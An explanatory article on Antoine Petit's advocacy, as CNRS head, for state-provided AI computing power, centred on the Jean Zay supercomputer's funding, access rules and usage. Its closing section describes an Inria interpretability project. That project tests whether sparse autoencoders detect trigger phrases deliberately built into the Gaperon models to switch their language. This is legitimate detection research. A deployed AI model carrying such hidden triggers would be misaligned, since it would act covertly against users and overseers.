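# Antoine Petit on public computing power for AI research and the Jean Zay supercomputer

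## Antoine Petit, the CNRS and the Jean Zay supercomputer

Antoine Petit is a French computer scientist who headed the Centre national de la recherche scientifique (CNRS), France's national centre for scientific research and the largest public research body in Europe, from January 2018 to February 2026. In those years he argued publicly that the state should give researchers the computing power, or compute, that artificial intelligence requires. The CNRS ran Jean Zay, a supercomputer on the Saclay plateau near Paris that the state had bought for this purpose. A supercomputer is a dense stack of servers joined by a fast network, so that each can work on a small part of one large problem. How much computing power public science needs, and who should own and use it, depends a good deal on what the machine consists of, who paid for it and who decides which researchers get time on it.

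### Petit's career

Petit received his doctorate from the Université Paris-Diderot in 1985 and became a professor at the ENS Cachan, a selective state school, in 1994. From 2001 he mostly held administrative posts. He oversaw mathematics and computing at the research ministry, directed the CNRS department for information science from 2004, and moved in 2006 to Inria, the national institute for computer science and applied mathematics, which he led from October 2014. President Emmanuel Macron confirmed his appointment as chairman and chief executive of the CNRS on 24 January 2018, according to the official notice *Antoine Petit named Chairman and CEO of the CNRS* (Science|Business, 2018). The ministry, Inria and the CNRS were all later involved in Jean Zay.

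The CNRS covers every scientific field. In the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 84* (2026), Maxime Michelet, the member of parliament who reported on the choice of Petit's successor, said it had nearly 35,000 staff, more than 1,000 research units and a budget of four billion euros a year. Petit's second term ended on 8 February 2026, and the post was vacant for four months. On 10 June, according to the CNRS (2026), Macron appointed Thierry Dauxois, a physicist who had run its physics institute.

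### Who pays, who buys and who runs the machine

Petit directed the CNRS, which operates Jean Zay. The state funded the supercomputer, and Petit did not control that money. The research ministry financed the early stages, and since 2023 the main source has been France 2030, a public investment plan of 54 billion euros.

A publicly owned company, the Grand équipement national de calcul intensif (GENCI), spends the money. The state founded GENCI in 2007 and holds 49 per cent of it. The CNRS and the atomic energy commission (CEA) hold 20 per cent each, the universities hold 10 per cent and Inria holds 1 per cent. GENCI buys the supercomputers for three national centres, which belong to the CNRS, the CEA and the universities, and allocates computing time on all of them. The CNRS centre, the Institut du développement et des ressources en informatique scientifique (IDRIS), houses and runs Jean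 Zay and helps its users.

There was also a little private money. Facebook gave three million dollars, which paid for additional AI capacity, according to Proux, Théodorou and Voury (2020) in *GENCI*. The gift came after Mark Zuckerberg promised in May 2018 to support French public research in the field.

Petit therefore spoke as an advocate and as the head of the operator. The CNRS had some influence on purchases because it owns a fifth of GENCI, and it said that the two had jointly chosen the supplier for the 2024 extension. But every extension needed money that ministers controlled, and Macron announced the largest one at the Vivatech trade fair in June 2023.

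### From the Villani report to a converged machine

The plan for a state supercomputer for AI did not begin with Petit either. On 28 March 2018, two months after Petit took office, the mathematician and member of parliament Cédric Villani published a report on AI. He recommended a network of interdisciplinary AI institutes, better careers in public research so that fewer scientists would leave for American companies, and a supercomputer designed specifically for AI applications. Macron announced a national AI strategy the same week, and the research ministry then asked GENCI to give AI researchers access to powerful machines.

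In *2025, année charnière pour l'Intelligence artificielle au service de la science*, a review from March 2026, GENCI gave two reasons why it could act on this request. IDRIS was due for a new supercomputer in 2019, and GENCI was already running the tender, so it added the needs of AI researchers to the specification. GENCI had also learned from talking to those researchers that the hardware they wanted could serve scientists who run simulations. The American manufacturer Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) signed the contract on 8 January 2019, little more than nine months after Villani's report. Stéphane Requena, GENCI's director of innovation and technology, told Culot (2019), in *Supercomputers*, that such a machine takes almost two years to prepare. AI researchers would probably have waited longer if the tender had not already been open.

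France got a converged supercomputer, one machine for both scientific simulation and AI, rather than the AI-only computer Villani had described. Simulations of the climate or of a fusion plasma had long run mainly on ordinary processors (CPUs), while most AI training uses GPUs, which do many calculations in parallel. The first version of Jean Zay combined 1,528 servers with only CPUs and 261 servers with four GPUs each.

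GENCI expected a shared machine to make better use of money, equipment and electricity, and it wanted to bring the two groups of researchers closer together. GENCI had an obvious interest in showing in its 2026 review that it had chosen well, but closer ties between the two groups were already first among its objectives in the month the machine entered full service (GENCI, 2019). The design was uncommon in Europe at the time, but Jamal Atif, then the CNRS representative for data science and AI, told Culot that the United States, Japan and China had adopted it long before.

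Jean Zay has since shifted heavily towards GPUs. In 2020, its CPU-only servers supplied 4.9 of its 28 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations per second), according to GENCI's *Annual Report 2020* (2020). By October 2025, these servers supplied 2.3 of 125.9 petaflops. Scientists who want a large share of Jean Zay for a simulation now need software that runs on GPUs, and some fields were late to adopt them. In the same report, Pascale Domingo, who chaired the committee for research on combustion and other reactive flows, wrote that her field did not yet use GPUs widely and was still adapting its programs.

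### The stages of the machine

GENCI has extended Jean Zay several times since 2019 and has placed a separate system, Dalia, beside it. V100, A100, H100 and Blackwell are successive generations of GPU from the American company Nvidia. Dalia's Blackwell chips are part of a product called the GB200. The speeds are theoretical peaks for the whole machine after each stage.

| Stage | Maker | GPUs added | Petaflops | Purchase cost |
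|---|---|---|---|---|
| First machine, in full service from 1 October 2019 | HPE | 1,044 V100 | 13.9 | Part of about €40 million for all stages before 2024 |
| Extension of summer 2020 | HPE | 1,404 V100 | 28 | Part of the same sum |
| Extension announced in November 2021, planned for January 2022 | HPE | 416 A100 | 36.85 | Part of the same sum |
| Extension of 2024, inaugurated on 13 May 2025 | Eviden | 1,456 H100 | 125.9 | €40 million |
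| Dalia, a separate system, announced on 17 November 2025 | Nvidia, through Eviden | 72 Blackwell | 2.9 | No price announced |

The estimate for the cost of the early stages rests on a remark by Philippe Lavocat, then head of GENCI. When the CNRS announced the 2024 extension, he said that its cost of 40 million euros equalled everything already invested in the existing machine. This brings the total for Jean Zay since 2019 to roughly 80 million euros, excluding Dalia. *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a report by the Cour des comptes, the national audit office, puts state spending on the first phase of the AI strategy, from 2018 to 2022, at 1.3 billion euros. The hardware bought for Jean Zay up to 2022 cost about 3 per cent of that amount.

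The GPU counts published by GENCI and the CNRS do not quite add up. After the summer of 2020 the machine held 2,696 V100s, of which 1,404 were new, according to the CNRS's *Jean Zay, France's most powerful supercomputer for research*. That leaves 1,292 older ones, 248 more than HPE had first installed. An inventory by Lechantre (2025), in *Le calcul au service de la connaissance*, lists 31 servers with eight V100s each, which makes 248. GENCI must have made a smaller addition between the launch and the summer of 2020, which would also explain why it calls the H100 purchase the fourth extension. For the A100 stage, GENCI's *A new partition dedicated to AI for the Jean Zay supercomputer* (2021) gives a planned total of "over 3,152" GPUs, but adding 416 A100s to the 2,696 V100s makes 3,112.

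Eviden, a subsidiary of the French group Atos, won the contract for the H100s in March 2024. According to GENCI's *New milestone for the French AI flagship, Jean Zay* (2024), thirteen pilot projects had exclusive use of the new part of the machine from July, and other users gained access in October. The inauguration in May 2025, which Petit attended, came seven months after general use began. IDRIS kept the A100s and 1,832 of the V100s and retired the other 864. Culot said the machine was expected to last six to seven years, so the oldest chips still in service in 2026 are reaching the end of that period.

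The figure of 125.9 petaflops is an awkward measure for AI because it counts calculations on 64-bit numbers, the double precision that many simulations require. AI training can use shorter, less exact numbers, which the newer chips process much faster. The CNRS calculated that the H100s would multiply the machine's capacity by 3.5 at double precision and by 13 at the reduced precision usual in AI. A theoretical peak also overstates the speed a machine reaches in practice. GENCI gives a peak of 99.9 petaflops for the H100 part alone. The TOP500 world list of supercomputers gives *Jean Zay H100* a lower peak of 71.42 petaflops and a measured speed of 52.18 on the standard test, which placed it 49th in June 2026.

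The measure is even more misleading for Dalia. Its 2.9 petaflops are a small fraction of Jean Zay's, but Nvidia built the system for calculations on 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers. One liquid-cooled rack holds all 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and very fast links let the GPUs share 13 terabytes of memory, which suits training and running large language models. IDRIS operates Dalia as a complement to Jean Zay, and GENCI (2025) planned to double its capacity by 2026.

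French officials have called this equipment "sovereign" from the start, meaning that it is under French or European control, but the word has not always referred to the same thing. In 2019 GENCI listed sovereign computing power for French AI research among the aims of a machine that HPE had built with Nvidia chips. Only its location and owner were French. Since 2024 the maker of the newest part has also been French, but the GPUs still come from Nvidia.

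### How a researcher gets time

GENCI allots time in GPU hours, each equal to one GPU used for one hour. The amount of computing done in an hour depends on the chip. According to Lechantre's figures, the H100 part delivers about eight times as many double-precision calculations per GPU as the V100 part. GENCI converts hours into V100 equivalents when it adds up totals for AI.

Applicants must do open research, meaning they must publish their results. If they do, they pay nothing for computing, storage, training or technical help, whether they work in a public laboratory or a company. They apply through a single website for all three national centres and choose between two routes depending on how much computing time they need.

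Small and medium requests go through dynamic access, which GENCI introduced for AI researchers in 2019 on the advice of Allistene, an alliance for computing research that Inria chaired. Atif's account helps to explain why they needed something quicker than the existing procedure. He told Culot that researchers in simulation develop an algorithm on their own computers and then move it to a large machine, whereas those in AI need the large machine to create the algorithm. Researchers can apply at any time of year for up to 50,000 GPU hours over twelve months, enough to run between five and six GPUs continuously, or 512 GPUs for four days. The head of the computing centre examines the request, calls in outside experts only if necessary, and usually answers within days. One person can hold at most two such allocations, for different subjects. Under the rules that Proux and colleagues described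 in 2020, doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers could lead these projects, while larger ones needed a permanent member of a laboratory.

Anyone who wants more than 50,000 GPU hours has to apply for regular access, which GENCI awards twice a year. Some 120 experts, on committees for fields from climate science to AI, judge the scientific and technical quality of each application and propose a number of hours. An evaluation committee that includes the heads of the expert committees draws up an overall proposal. An allocation committee, chaired by GENCI and including the computing centres, then fits the proposal to the time available on each machine. The CNRS takes part in this last decision through IDRIS but cannot make it alone. The three steps take about seven weeks, according to Lechantre's timetable. Successful projects receive up to several million hours for a year and can request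 more after six months. Users who need much less time than they asked for should return the surplus early, or they will have to justify it when they apply for renewal.

Some medical research cannot use either route. None of the three centres has the certificate that French law requires for hosting health data, so researchers cannot bring records that doctors or hospitals collected during care. They can use health data there only if it was gathered purely for research and the patients' names were replaced with codes.

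Many of the scientists who come to Jean Zay have never used a supercomputer, and IDRIS engineers help them adapt their programs. In 2021 nine AI specialists from the CNRS and Inria joined the IDRIS support teams, bringing the total to 21 people. The France 2030 grant for the H100s came with a further 10 million euros for support staff, a quarter of what the state paid for the equipment.

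## Petit's case for state-provided computing power

Petit gave his fullest account of what AI could do for science, and of the machine this required, in a two-page essay in October 2025, four months before he left the CNRS. The essay was for a white paper by Teratec, a French association of suppliers and users of high-performance computing. He had made parts of the case earlier, in parliamentary hearings before each of his two terms, in January 2018 and February 2022, and in short quotations for press releases about Jean Zay. None of these texts contains the whole argument, and Petit left some of its steps unstated.

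Petit began arguing publicly for computing power late. In January 2018 he asked neither chamber of parliament for a supercomputer. When a senator, Marie-Pierre Monier, asked what place he would give to research on AI, he answered that he did not intend to promote his own disciplines at the CNRS, according to the hearing record of the Sénat (2018). The committee's chair recalled him telling senators that France was a champion at producing reports on AI but invested too little in research. That complaint was about research funding in general, and it came two months before Villani recommended a supercomputer. Four years later, in his opening statement in the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. Antoine Petit* (2022), Petit named AI as one of six social challenges for the CNRS but again did not request computing power, although Jean Zay had been in full service for more than two years.

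In the press releases about Jean Zay, Petit mostly gave conclusions without reasons. In November 2021, when GENCI announced the A100 extension, he called stronger computing resources "essential" for emerging challenges in French research. In March 2024 he said that the H100s would help with the challenges of foundation models, large models that users can adapt to many tasks. At the inauguration in May 2025 he called Jean Zay "the jewel of French supercomputers" and said that France needed it to respond to major scientific challenges, according to the CNRS's *Jean Zay supercomputer* (2025). He did not say which challenges, or why a smaller machine would not have been enough. The only reason he gave in these ceremonial remarks was in 2024, when he mentioned attracting researchers.

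The people quoted alongside Petit used stronger language. In the CNRS release of March 2024, Bruno Bonnell, who was in charge of France 2030, spoke of a "frantic race for artificial intelligence", and the economy minister, Bruno Le Maire, wanted AI to develop "under sovereign conditions". *Supercalculateurs*, CNRS Le Journal's 2019 introduction to Jean Zay, also described the machine as joining a frantic world race in which computing capacity is linked to national power. In his own quotation in the 2024 release, Petit mentioned neither a race nor sovereignty. When he spoke of competition, he usually meant competition for people.

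### Competition for researchers

The phrase from 2024 completes an argument that Petit had begun in 2018. With each step dated, it runs as follows:

1. Countries compete for researchers, and the competition is growing fiercer (January 2018), partly because there are more players (February 2022).
2. Researchers choose a workplace for its scientific environment as well as for its pay (January 2018 and February 2022).
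3. Jean Zay makes France more attractive and lets it contribute to AI research at the highest international level (March 2024).
4. The state should therefore provide such a machine (the implied conclusion).

Petit supported the first two steps well. The Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. Antoine Petit* (2018) records him telling deputies in January 2018 that a new researcher with ten or twelve years of higher education earned at most 2,500 euros a month before tax, and that a neighbouring country might offer double. He said the CNRS still attracted people from all over the world because young researchers also cared about the scientific environment. By 2022 a new law had raised starting pay to at least twice the minimum wage, but Petit said that Switzerland or Germany could still pay one and a half times or twice as much. France therefore had a reason to compete on equipment, since it could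 not match those salaries.

Petit gave very little evidence for the third step. In the French original of the CNRS release (2024), he called Jean Zay a "facteur d'attractivité", a factor that makes France attractive. The English version translated this as "a key factor". He named no researcher who had come to France or stayed there because of the machine. By his own figures, French institutes were also recruiting well abroad without it. In January 2018, a year before HPE signed the contract for Jean Zay, more than half of the researchers Inria hired each year were foreign. AI researchers probably care more about a supercomputer than most scientists do, since they need one to develop their algorithms, but Petit did not break down his recruitment figures by field.

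When deputies asked Petit in 2022 how to make France more attractive, he proposed giving new researchers money to start their own groups. A package of 200,000 euros for each of the 250 researchers the CNRS recruited every year would cost 50 million euros annually. The state later spent a one-time sum of 50 million euros on the H100s and accompanying support staff. Petit never compared the two as ways of attracting people. He could have defended the machine by saying that thousands of scientists share it, whereas a package helps one recruit, but that would be an argument about research output more than about recruitment.

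The 2022 hearing also helps to explain why the money had to come from ministers. Petit told the deputies that combined public and private spending on research and development in France had stood at 2.2 per cent of GDP for 25 years, against a European target of 3 per cent. He warned that France could cease to be a major scientific country and see its sovereignty called into question, meaning national independence in general, not control of any particular machine. The CNRS had little to spare, since 2.3 billion of the 2.7 billion euros it received from the state in 2021 went on pay. The H100 extension alone would have taken about a tenth of the remaining 400 million. Petit did not apply these figures to computing, but they support his case better than the phrase about attractiveness does.

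### A machine for every discipline

In the Teratec essay, Petit argued that AI promises to speed up discovery in all disciplines. The CNRS wanted French research to be among the best in the world at using it, so one of its priorities was to offer researchers and innovators a converged supercomputer. This argument fits the design of Jean Zay better than the argument about talent does, because a country that only wanted to attract AI specialists could have bought the AI-only machine that Villani described.

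Petit pointed out that AI was nearly 70 years old and "not born with ChatGPT", and that other sciences had used it for almost as long. His examples were bioinformatics and particle physics, where researchers at CERN have to process enormous amounts of data. He also cited the 2024 Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry. The chemistry prize shows that AI can help a science other than computing, but it is an awkward example for an advocate of public computing, because half of it went to two researchers at Google DeepMind, a company laboratory that can do such work on its own machines.

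The CNRS acted on the same view when it created a centre called AISSAI in 2021 to bring all disciplines together around AI, and when it opened posts for scientists from other fields who knew data science. Petit expected the most promising innovations to come from what he called "X+IA", where X might be medicines, materials, satellites or connected clothing. He reported that more than one in five of the start-ups that came out of CNRS laboratories each year relied significantly on AI, nearly all in combination with another discipline, and he called this an "incontestable" sign of success.

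The sign is easier to dispute than Petit acknowledged. He had told the deputies in 2022 that the CNRS and its university partners created almost a hundred start-ups a year, so the share amounts to about twenty companies. Investors and founders everywhere were turning to AI in those years, and Petit did not say how many start-ups from other institutions did the same, or how many of the twenty had used Jean Zay. The figure supports his point that AI was spreading across disciplines, but it does not show how much computing each discipline needs, since a biologist who applies an existing model needs far less than a team that trains a new one.

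### Quick access and support engineers

Petit believed that the state had to do more than buy chips. In the essay he attributed much of Jean Zay's success to the conditions it offered users, namely quick, simplified access for "small" projects and a network of engineers who support and train research teams. Teratec's English version makes the quick access seem to depend on the engineers, but in the French the two are separate. The premises are that a supercomputer helps only the scientists who can get access to it and make it work, and that many of them cannot do so without help. It follows that the state should pay for people and simple procedures as well as hardware.

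The need for support staff is the most consistent part of Petit's case. In January 2018, before Jean Zay existed, he told the deputies that support staff were "absolutely essential" in every field. In November 2021 he stressed that the CNRS was working to give users of IDRIS the best support. He had an institutional interest in saying so, because the CNRS employed many of the support engineers, but the point is plausible because many of Jean Zay's users had never worked on a supercomputer.

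This is an argument against a government buying equipment without helping researchers use it. It does not show that the government has to own the equipment, because an engineer could also help a scientist use rented machines.

Easy access for small projects also seems hard to reconcile with what Petit said about the purpose of the CNRS. He told the deputies in 2022 that its job was to help very good researchers become some of the best in the world, and that helping good researchers become very good was important work for others. He compared this to helping athletes who had qualified for the Olympics win a medal, rather than helping others qualify. Dynamic access is closer to helping others qualify, since it is open even to doctoral students. The two positions are compatible if Jean Zay is a national service that the CNRS happens to run. Petit described it roughly this way in 2025, when he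 spoke of offering computing power to "the entire national community". In that case, however, the machine serves a different mission from the one he had set for the CNRS.

### Concentrated computing and private laboratories

Petit's remaining arguments concern who controls AI. Near the end of the essay, he listed several problems that the use of AI in science creates for society. Computing power is expensive, and a few players hold much of it and much of the data. Scientists therefore have unequal access to both, and they increasingly depend on proprietary tools. A state-provided machine that any researcher can use free of charge would reduce the inequality and perhaps the dependence too.

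Petit did not write that last sentence. He concluded from the list that scientific AI needed more transparency, more explainability and better governance, and that scientists should mobilise for this, at least across Europe. A page earlier, he had described Jean Zay as a CNRS priority, but he did not present it as the answer to concentration. Others had made the connection before him. In GENCI's November 2021 announcement, Renaud Vedel, who coordinated the national AI strategy, said the strategy treated equal access to supercomputers as key, on Villani's recommendation. Petit's quotation in the same announcement did not mention equal access.

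He also did not name the "few players". American technology companies are the obvious candidates, but he rarely compared public research with private AI laboratories directly, and this part of his case is mostly implied. He spoke of such laboratories in friendly terms in 2018. As head of Inria, he listed Facebook, Samsung and Fujitsu among its partners and said foreign companies were often easier to work with than French ones. The French researcher Yann LeCun led Facebook's AI laboratory while remaining a professor at New York University, and Petit praised this arrangement as an excellent way to develop relations between companies and universities.

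Petit also did not mind losing researchers to companies. He told the senators that researchers who left Inria at the end of fixed-term contracts received between ten and twenty offers from private laboratories, and that the country benefited when more people with doctorates went into business. He accepted departures as long as others arrived, whereas Villani wanted to stop scientists from leaving for American firms.

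By October 2025 his tone had changed, and in his essay he listed large multinationals among those who might seize AI for themselves, though he also celebrated start-ups and cooperation with companies. In 2018 he had treated private laboratories mainly as partners and employers, and he later added a concern about dependence. He did not explain the change. He also did not say what a public laboratory could do with Jean Zay that a private one could not or would not do, although this is the comparison his argument most needs.

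### The risks Petit named

In the essay, Petit wrote more about the dangers of AI than about Jean Zay. He called AI's energy use and carbon footprint "a major handicap". In the short term, he wanted more efficient algorithms, low-carbon infrastructure, "frugal" models with fewer parameters, and policies to moderate use. In the longer term, he hoped for new kinds of computing, such as quantum or DNA computing.

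These proposals complicate his request for more capacity. If frugal models succeed, each project will need less computing, and the same machine can serve more people. But the saving disappears if researchers respond by running more projects, which may be why he also asked for moderation. He did not say which uses to curb or who should decide. On a public machine, the committees that judge large requests could at least make that decision, because they can refuse them.

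He also asked for safer AI, by which he mainly meant reliable AI. Scientists have to be able to verify and explain results that AI produces or helps to produce. Petit saw three obstacles: models can spread and amplify biases in scientific data, their growing complexity makes results hard to interpret, and they remain vulnerable to attacks and to being fed false data. The concern fits his training. According to CIFAR's *Antoine Petit*, a page by the Canadian research organisation whose national AI strategy he advises, he specialised in formal methods, the mathematical techniques computer scientists use to specify a system and verify that it behaves as intended.

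The 2025 essay also marks a change from 2018, when Petit told the senators during a discussion of the software that allocates university places that "fundamentally, an algorithm does what it is told to do". He applied this to AI as well. The remark is much more accurate for a program whose rules officials have chosen than for a large trained model, because nobody writes down the rules that such a model follows. The essay takes account of this difficulty.

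Petit also worried about scientific integrity. He wrote that the use of AI raised problems for publication and peer review, that researchers often could not trace the data behind a result, and that others could not reproduce it. He feared mass errors and even the manipulation of results. More computing power does not solve these problems by itself and could make them worse, since a faster machine also produces unreliable results faster. But a team with its own access to a large machine can train a model on data it knows and rerun the work, whereas a team that rents a company's model often cannot inspect the training data. Petit did not connect his worries about proprietary tools and verification, but together they make a stronger argument for public computing than either does alone.

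### National advantage and the common good

Petit ends the essay by saying that AI should become a "bien commun", a common good that benefits everyone, and that "a few" should not seize it, whether they are states, large multinationals or individuals. He called this a matter of "planetary democracy", which the English version softens to "governance for global democracy".

Petit lists states first among possible monopolists, so state ownership alone does not make a machine serve the common good. That depends on who may use it and who benefits from the results. Jean Zay partly meets this standard, because researchers who get free computing time on it must publish what they find, and anyone in the world can then build on their work.

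The argument about talent supports the opposite conclusion. A supercomputer attracts researchers to France only as long as they cannot find an equally good one elsewhere. Someone who wants AI to be a common good should hope that every country gives its scientists such a machine, but France would then lose its advantage in recruitment. Petit was aware of the general difficulty. He told the deputies in 2022 that research was a complex mixture of cooperation and competition, and that it was "neither French nor European, but worldwide". He did not say whether cooperation or competition should prevail when a government decides how to share computing time.

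In practice, Petit settled on a European approach. He wanted to strengthen the Jean Zay model and open it to the rest of the continent through AI Factory France, a project led by GENCI that offers computing, training and support. He also wanted partnerships with European cloud companies, so that a "decentralised, interoperable and sovereign" group of AI providers could compete worldwide. "Sovereign" seems to mean that the providers are European. Earlier in the essay, he had used the word for Jean Zay, which is French-owned but runs on American chips.

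A European solution would give more researchers access than a French one, and it might weaken the dominance of the largest companies, but it would still leave out most of the world's scientists. In the essay, Petit mentioned CNRS partnerships in AI with Canada, Japan and Singapore, and others in preparation with Australia and Morocco, but he did not propose giving researchers in those countries time on the machine.

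## How much computing power public science needs

Petit asked for more computing power but never said how much would be enough. Some advocates want public researchers to be able to train models close to those of the leading companies. GENCI's record of use fits the more modest aim of having a machine large enough for the sciences that use AI and for research on AI itself, which takes far less computing power than training such models. Other researchers think science should favour smaller models and lower energy use, and could manage with less computing power than it has now.

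### Requests and hours

In 2023 the Cour des comptes found that Jean Zay had met "a real need", which GENCI quoted in its review of March 2026. GENCI had an interest in quoting this, but the auditors reached a similar conclusion in their later report, which counted the opening of computing equipment among the successes of the first phase of the AI strategy and noted that requests had exceeded capacity after every extension. The 2023 finding rested partly on a consultation of AI researchers, who were unlikely to call a free supercomputer unnecessary.

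The number of AI projects rose from 72 at the start to 1,693 in 2025, though the later figure also covers Adastra, the machine at the universities' computing centre. If those projects had shared Jean Zay's H100s equally, each would have had less than one.

The people in charge disagree about how far demand exceeds supply. GENCI's review says that saturation on Jean Zay reached a factor of five in 2025, and the Cour des comptes put requests at more than five times the available supply. In GENCI's *Rapport d'activités* for the same year, a message from one of GENCI's shareholders puts the figure at nearly five. In the same report, Pierre-François Lavallée, the director of IDRIS, says that requests for the new part of the machine were two to three times its capacity. Marjorie Bertolus, who chairs the evaluation committee, writes that the great majority of requests could be met.

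Some of this depends on what one counts. Most AI projects are small, so a committee can satisfy most applicants and still refuse most of the hours requested if a few large projects ask for a great many. But the totals for the three national centres also suggest a shortage smaller than fivefold. Researchers asked for 171 million GPU hours in 2025. GENCI granted almost 100 million to AI projects, in V100 equivalents, and says this was 80 per cent of all the GPU time it granted, so the total was about 125 million. If both figures use the same unit, which GENCI does not specify, requests exceeded grants by a little over a third. The factor of five probably describes the H100s, which were in high demand, rather than public computing as a whole.

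Requests are also a weak measure of need when computing time is free. Applicants who expect the committee to cut their award have a reason to ask for too much. GENCI's satisfaction survey is not conclusive evidence of need either, because it went to people who already had access. Of those who responded, 99 per cent were satisfied and about 70 per cent expected to need more GPU time.

Projects under GENCI's AI committee received 74 million GPU hours in 2025, in V100 equivalents, and used 36 million. This seems to be the most damaging figure for the case for a larger machine. GENCI gave no reason for the gap, but the timing of allocations may explain most of it. An allocation lasts a year, and the 74 million seems to be the total granted to projects that began in 2025. A team that started in July and worked at a steady pace would have used half its hours by 31 December. If starting dates were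 spread evenly over the year, the average for all teams would also be half, close to the 49 per cent GENCI reported.

That is a guess about how GENCI counted, and other explanations are possible. Teams may have asked for more than they needed, which would weaken the case for expansion, or their jobs may have waited too long in the queue because the machine was crowded, which would strengthen it. Figures for allocations that had run their full twelve months would show whether a large gap remained.

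### Enough to train models near the frontier

LAION, a German non-profit that assembles open data for training AI, made the most ambitious request. In a petition of March 2023 it called for an international, publicly funded facility with 100,000 AI chips, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN. LAION argued that the largest models can do things that smaller ones cannot, and that companies disclose little about how they train them. Scientists who cannot build such a model have to rely on what the companies say about how it works and how safe it is. The European Union has since planned "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each, though it wants private investors to pay for much of them.

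Supporters of this view can point out that Jean Zay once came fairly close. In 2022 BigScience, an open collaboration of more than a thousand researchers, used it to train BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training). According to the BigScience paper on the model, training ran on 384 A100s for about three and a half months and took 1.08 million GPU hours. It occupied almost all of the A100 extension GENCI had just installed. The Cour des comptes considers that BLOOM performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

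The auditors call GPT-3 BLOOM's contemporary, but OpenAI had published it two years earlier. They regret that BLOOM never became a product comparable to ChatGPT. They blame the project's lack of strong governance, saying that stronger governance could have brought in a consortium of companies and enough money, and they do not mention a lack of chips. That diagnosis is reasonable for 2022, but it would not be now, because the leading companies have increased their computing power much faster than France has.

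Jean Zay's 1,456 H100s can supply at most 12.75 million GPU hours a year, with every GPU running for all 8,760 hours. The table compares several pieces of work with that maximum. For BLOOM, it assumes that an H100 is about three times as fast as an A100 at the reduced precision used in training.

| Work | GPU hours | Share of one year of all the H100s |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, 2022 | 1.08 million (A100) | about 3% |
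| Study of ion channels, Université de Lorraine | over 400,000 (H100) | 3% |
| Language model by the company LightOn, 2025 | 800,000 (H100) | 6% |
| Ten pilot projects on the new H100s, together | 3.8 million (H100) | 30% |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 | 30.8 million (H100) | 242% |

GENCI's figure for LightOn conflicts with another in the same review, of about 630,000 hours a year on the H100s for all companies together. GENCI says this was 70 per cent of the hours used there. The whole partition would then have delivered some 900,000 hours, or 7 per cent of its maximum, which is not credible when applicants are being turned away. The all-company figure, which is the lower one, must be wrong or cover only part of the use.

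Meta said when it released Llama 3.1 that it had trained the largest version on up to 16,000 H100s at once. The same work would take two years and five months on Jean Zay's H100s, and nobody else could use them during that time. Llama 3.1 is also an old model now. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 study by Pilz, Sanders and colleagues published with the research group Epoch AI, found that the largest known AI system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus in Tennessee, had 200,000 chips. If those chips are treated as equal to H100s, Colossus could do in less than three days what Jean Zay's H100s do in a year. Companies have built larger sites since.

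This gap is partly a political choice. When Jean Zay opened in 2019, it was far behind other public machines too, with less than a tenth of the peak speed of the American government's Summit. But governments in general have fallen behind companies. Pilz and colleagues estimated that companies owned 40 per cent of the computing power in the world's AI supercomputers in 2019 and 80 per cent in 2025.

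France's next large machine, Alice Recoque, will not close the gap. The French company Bull is building it for a site near Paris, and it should enter service in 2027 with a peak of more than one exaflop, about eight times Jean Zay's. Its budget is 554 million euros, including five years of operation, and France will share it with European partners. A system eight times the size of the H100 partition would still need three and a half months, with no other users, to train a model like Meta's from 2024. The Cour des comptes concluded that the state would no longer be able to pay for most of the infrastructure AI requires.

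French public science therefore cannot compete with the leading private laboratories in training the largest general models. The CNRS's claim that Jean Zay lets France contribute to AI research at the highest international level can only be true of other kinds of research.

### Enough for science and for the study of AI

Those other kinds make up nearly all the work on the machine. GENCI announced that in 2025, for the first time, it had granted more hours to "AI for science" than to AI as a subject in itself. According to its own accounts, about three quarters of the hours for AI went to projects under the AI committee, but many of these projects probably apply AI to another field. Only 29 per cent of the AI projects went through other committees, while 67 per cent were in physics, the life sciences, health or the environment.

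AION-1, an astronomy model that a CNRS team trained as one of the ten pilot projects, is a good example of what this scale allows. Telescopes produce images, spectra and single measurements such as brightness, and astronomers used to train a separate model for each kind of data and each task. In AION-1, a specialised encoder turns each kind of data into a sequence of discrete units, much like the words in a language model, and labels every unit with its type and the instrument it came from. This lets one model learn from all these kinds of data at once. The team trained it on 120 terabytes of data, and according to GENCI, adapting it to a new task takes only a few hours.

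GENCI calls AION-1 the largest AI model trained in astrophysics. It has a little over three billion parameters, less than a fiftieth as many as BLOOM. Researchers using a public machine can evidently lead a scientific field with a model that would count as small in a company laboratory, because companies have little reason to build one for studying galaxies.

The machine also produces data that others can use to train AI models. For the DynaRepo project, researchers in Nancy simulated the movements of 700 molecular systems for a total of 1.1 milliseconds, a long time in this field, and AI models now use the results. The ion-channel study in the table, by Mounir Tarek's group in Lorraine, combines simulation and machine learning to model the tiny gates in nerve cells that can cause epilepsy or irregular heartbeats when they fail. Projects like these use a few per cent of the H100s' yearly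 hours, and many use far less.

However, some disciplines have little use today for more GPUs for AI, even if Petit is right that AI will help every discipline. Virginie Grandgirard, who reports for the committee on theoretical and plasma physics, wrote that AI was still marginal in its projects and that its potential there "remains to be demonstrated". Her field nearly tripled its GPU use in 2025, but the increase was for ordinary simulation. In biology and health, more than 90 per cent of the computing done under the field's committee ran on ordinary processors.

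Research on AI itself can also achieve a lot with modest equipment. An Inria team called ALMAnaCH set out to study the interpretability and safety of French language models on Dalia, the small system beside Jean Zay. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that learns to represent the model's internal activity as a combination of many simple features, only a few of which are active at any moment. If the method works, researchers can see which concepts the model is using.

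The team planned to begin with Inria's own Gaperon models, which have 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Inria had deliberately built in trigger phrases that make the models switch to another language. The researchers know this hidden behaviour is there, so they can check whether the autoencoder finds it. Djamé Seddah, a senior researcher on the team, said the aim was to bring performance and transparency closer together. GENCI described the project's aims but has not announced results.

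The project was to last three months. Even with all 72 of Dalia's GPUs to itself, which it did not have, the team could have used at most about 158,000 GPU hours. The researchers needed a model whose training they controlled and could document, which money for chips does not buy.

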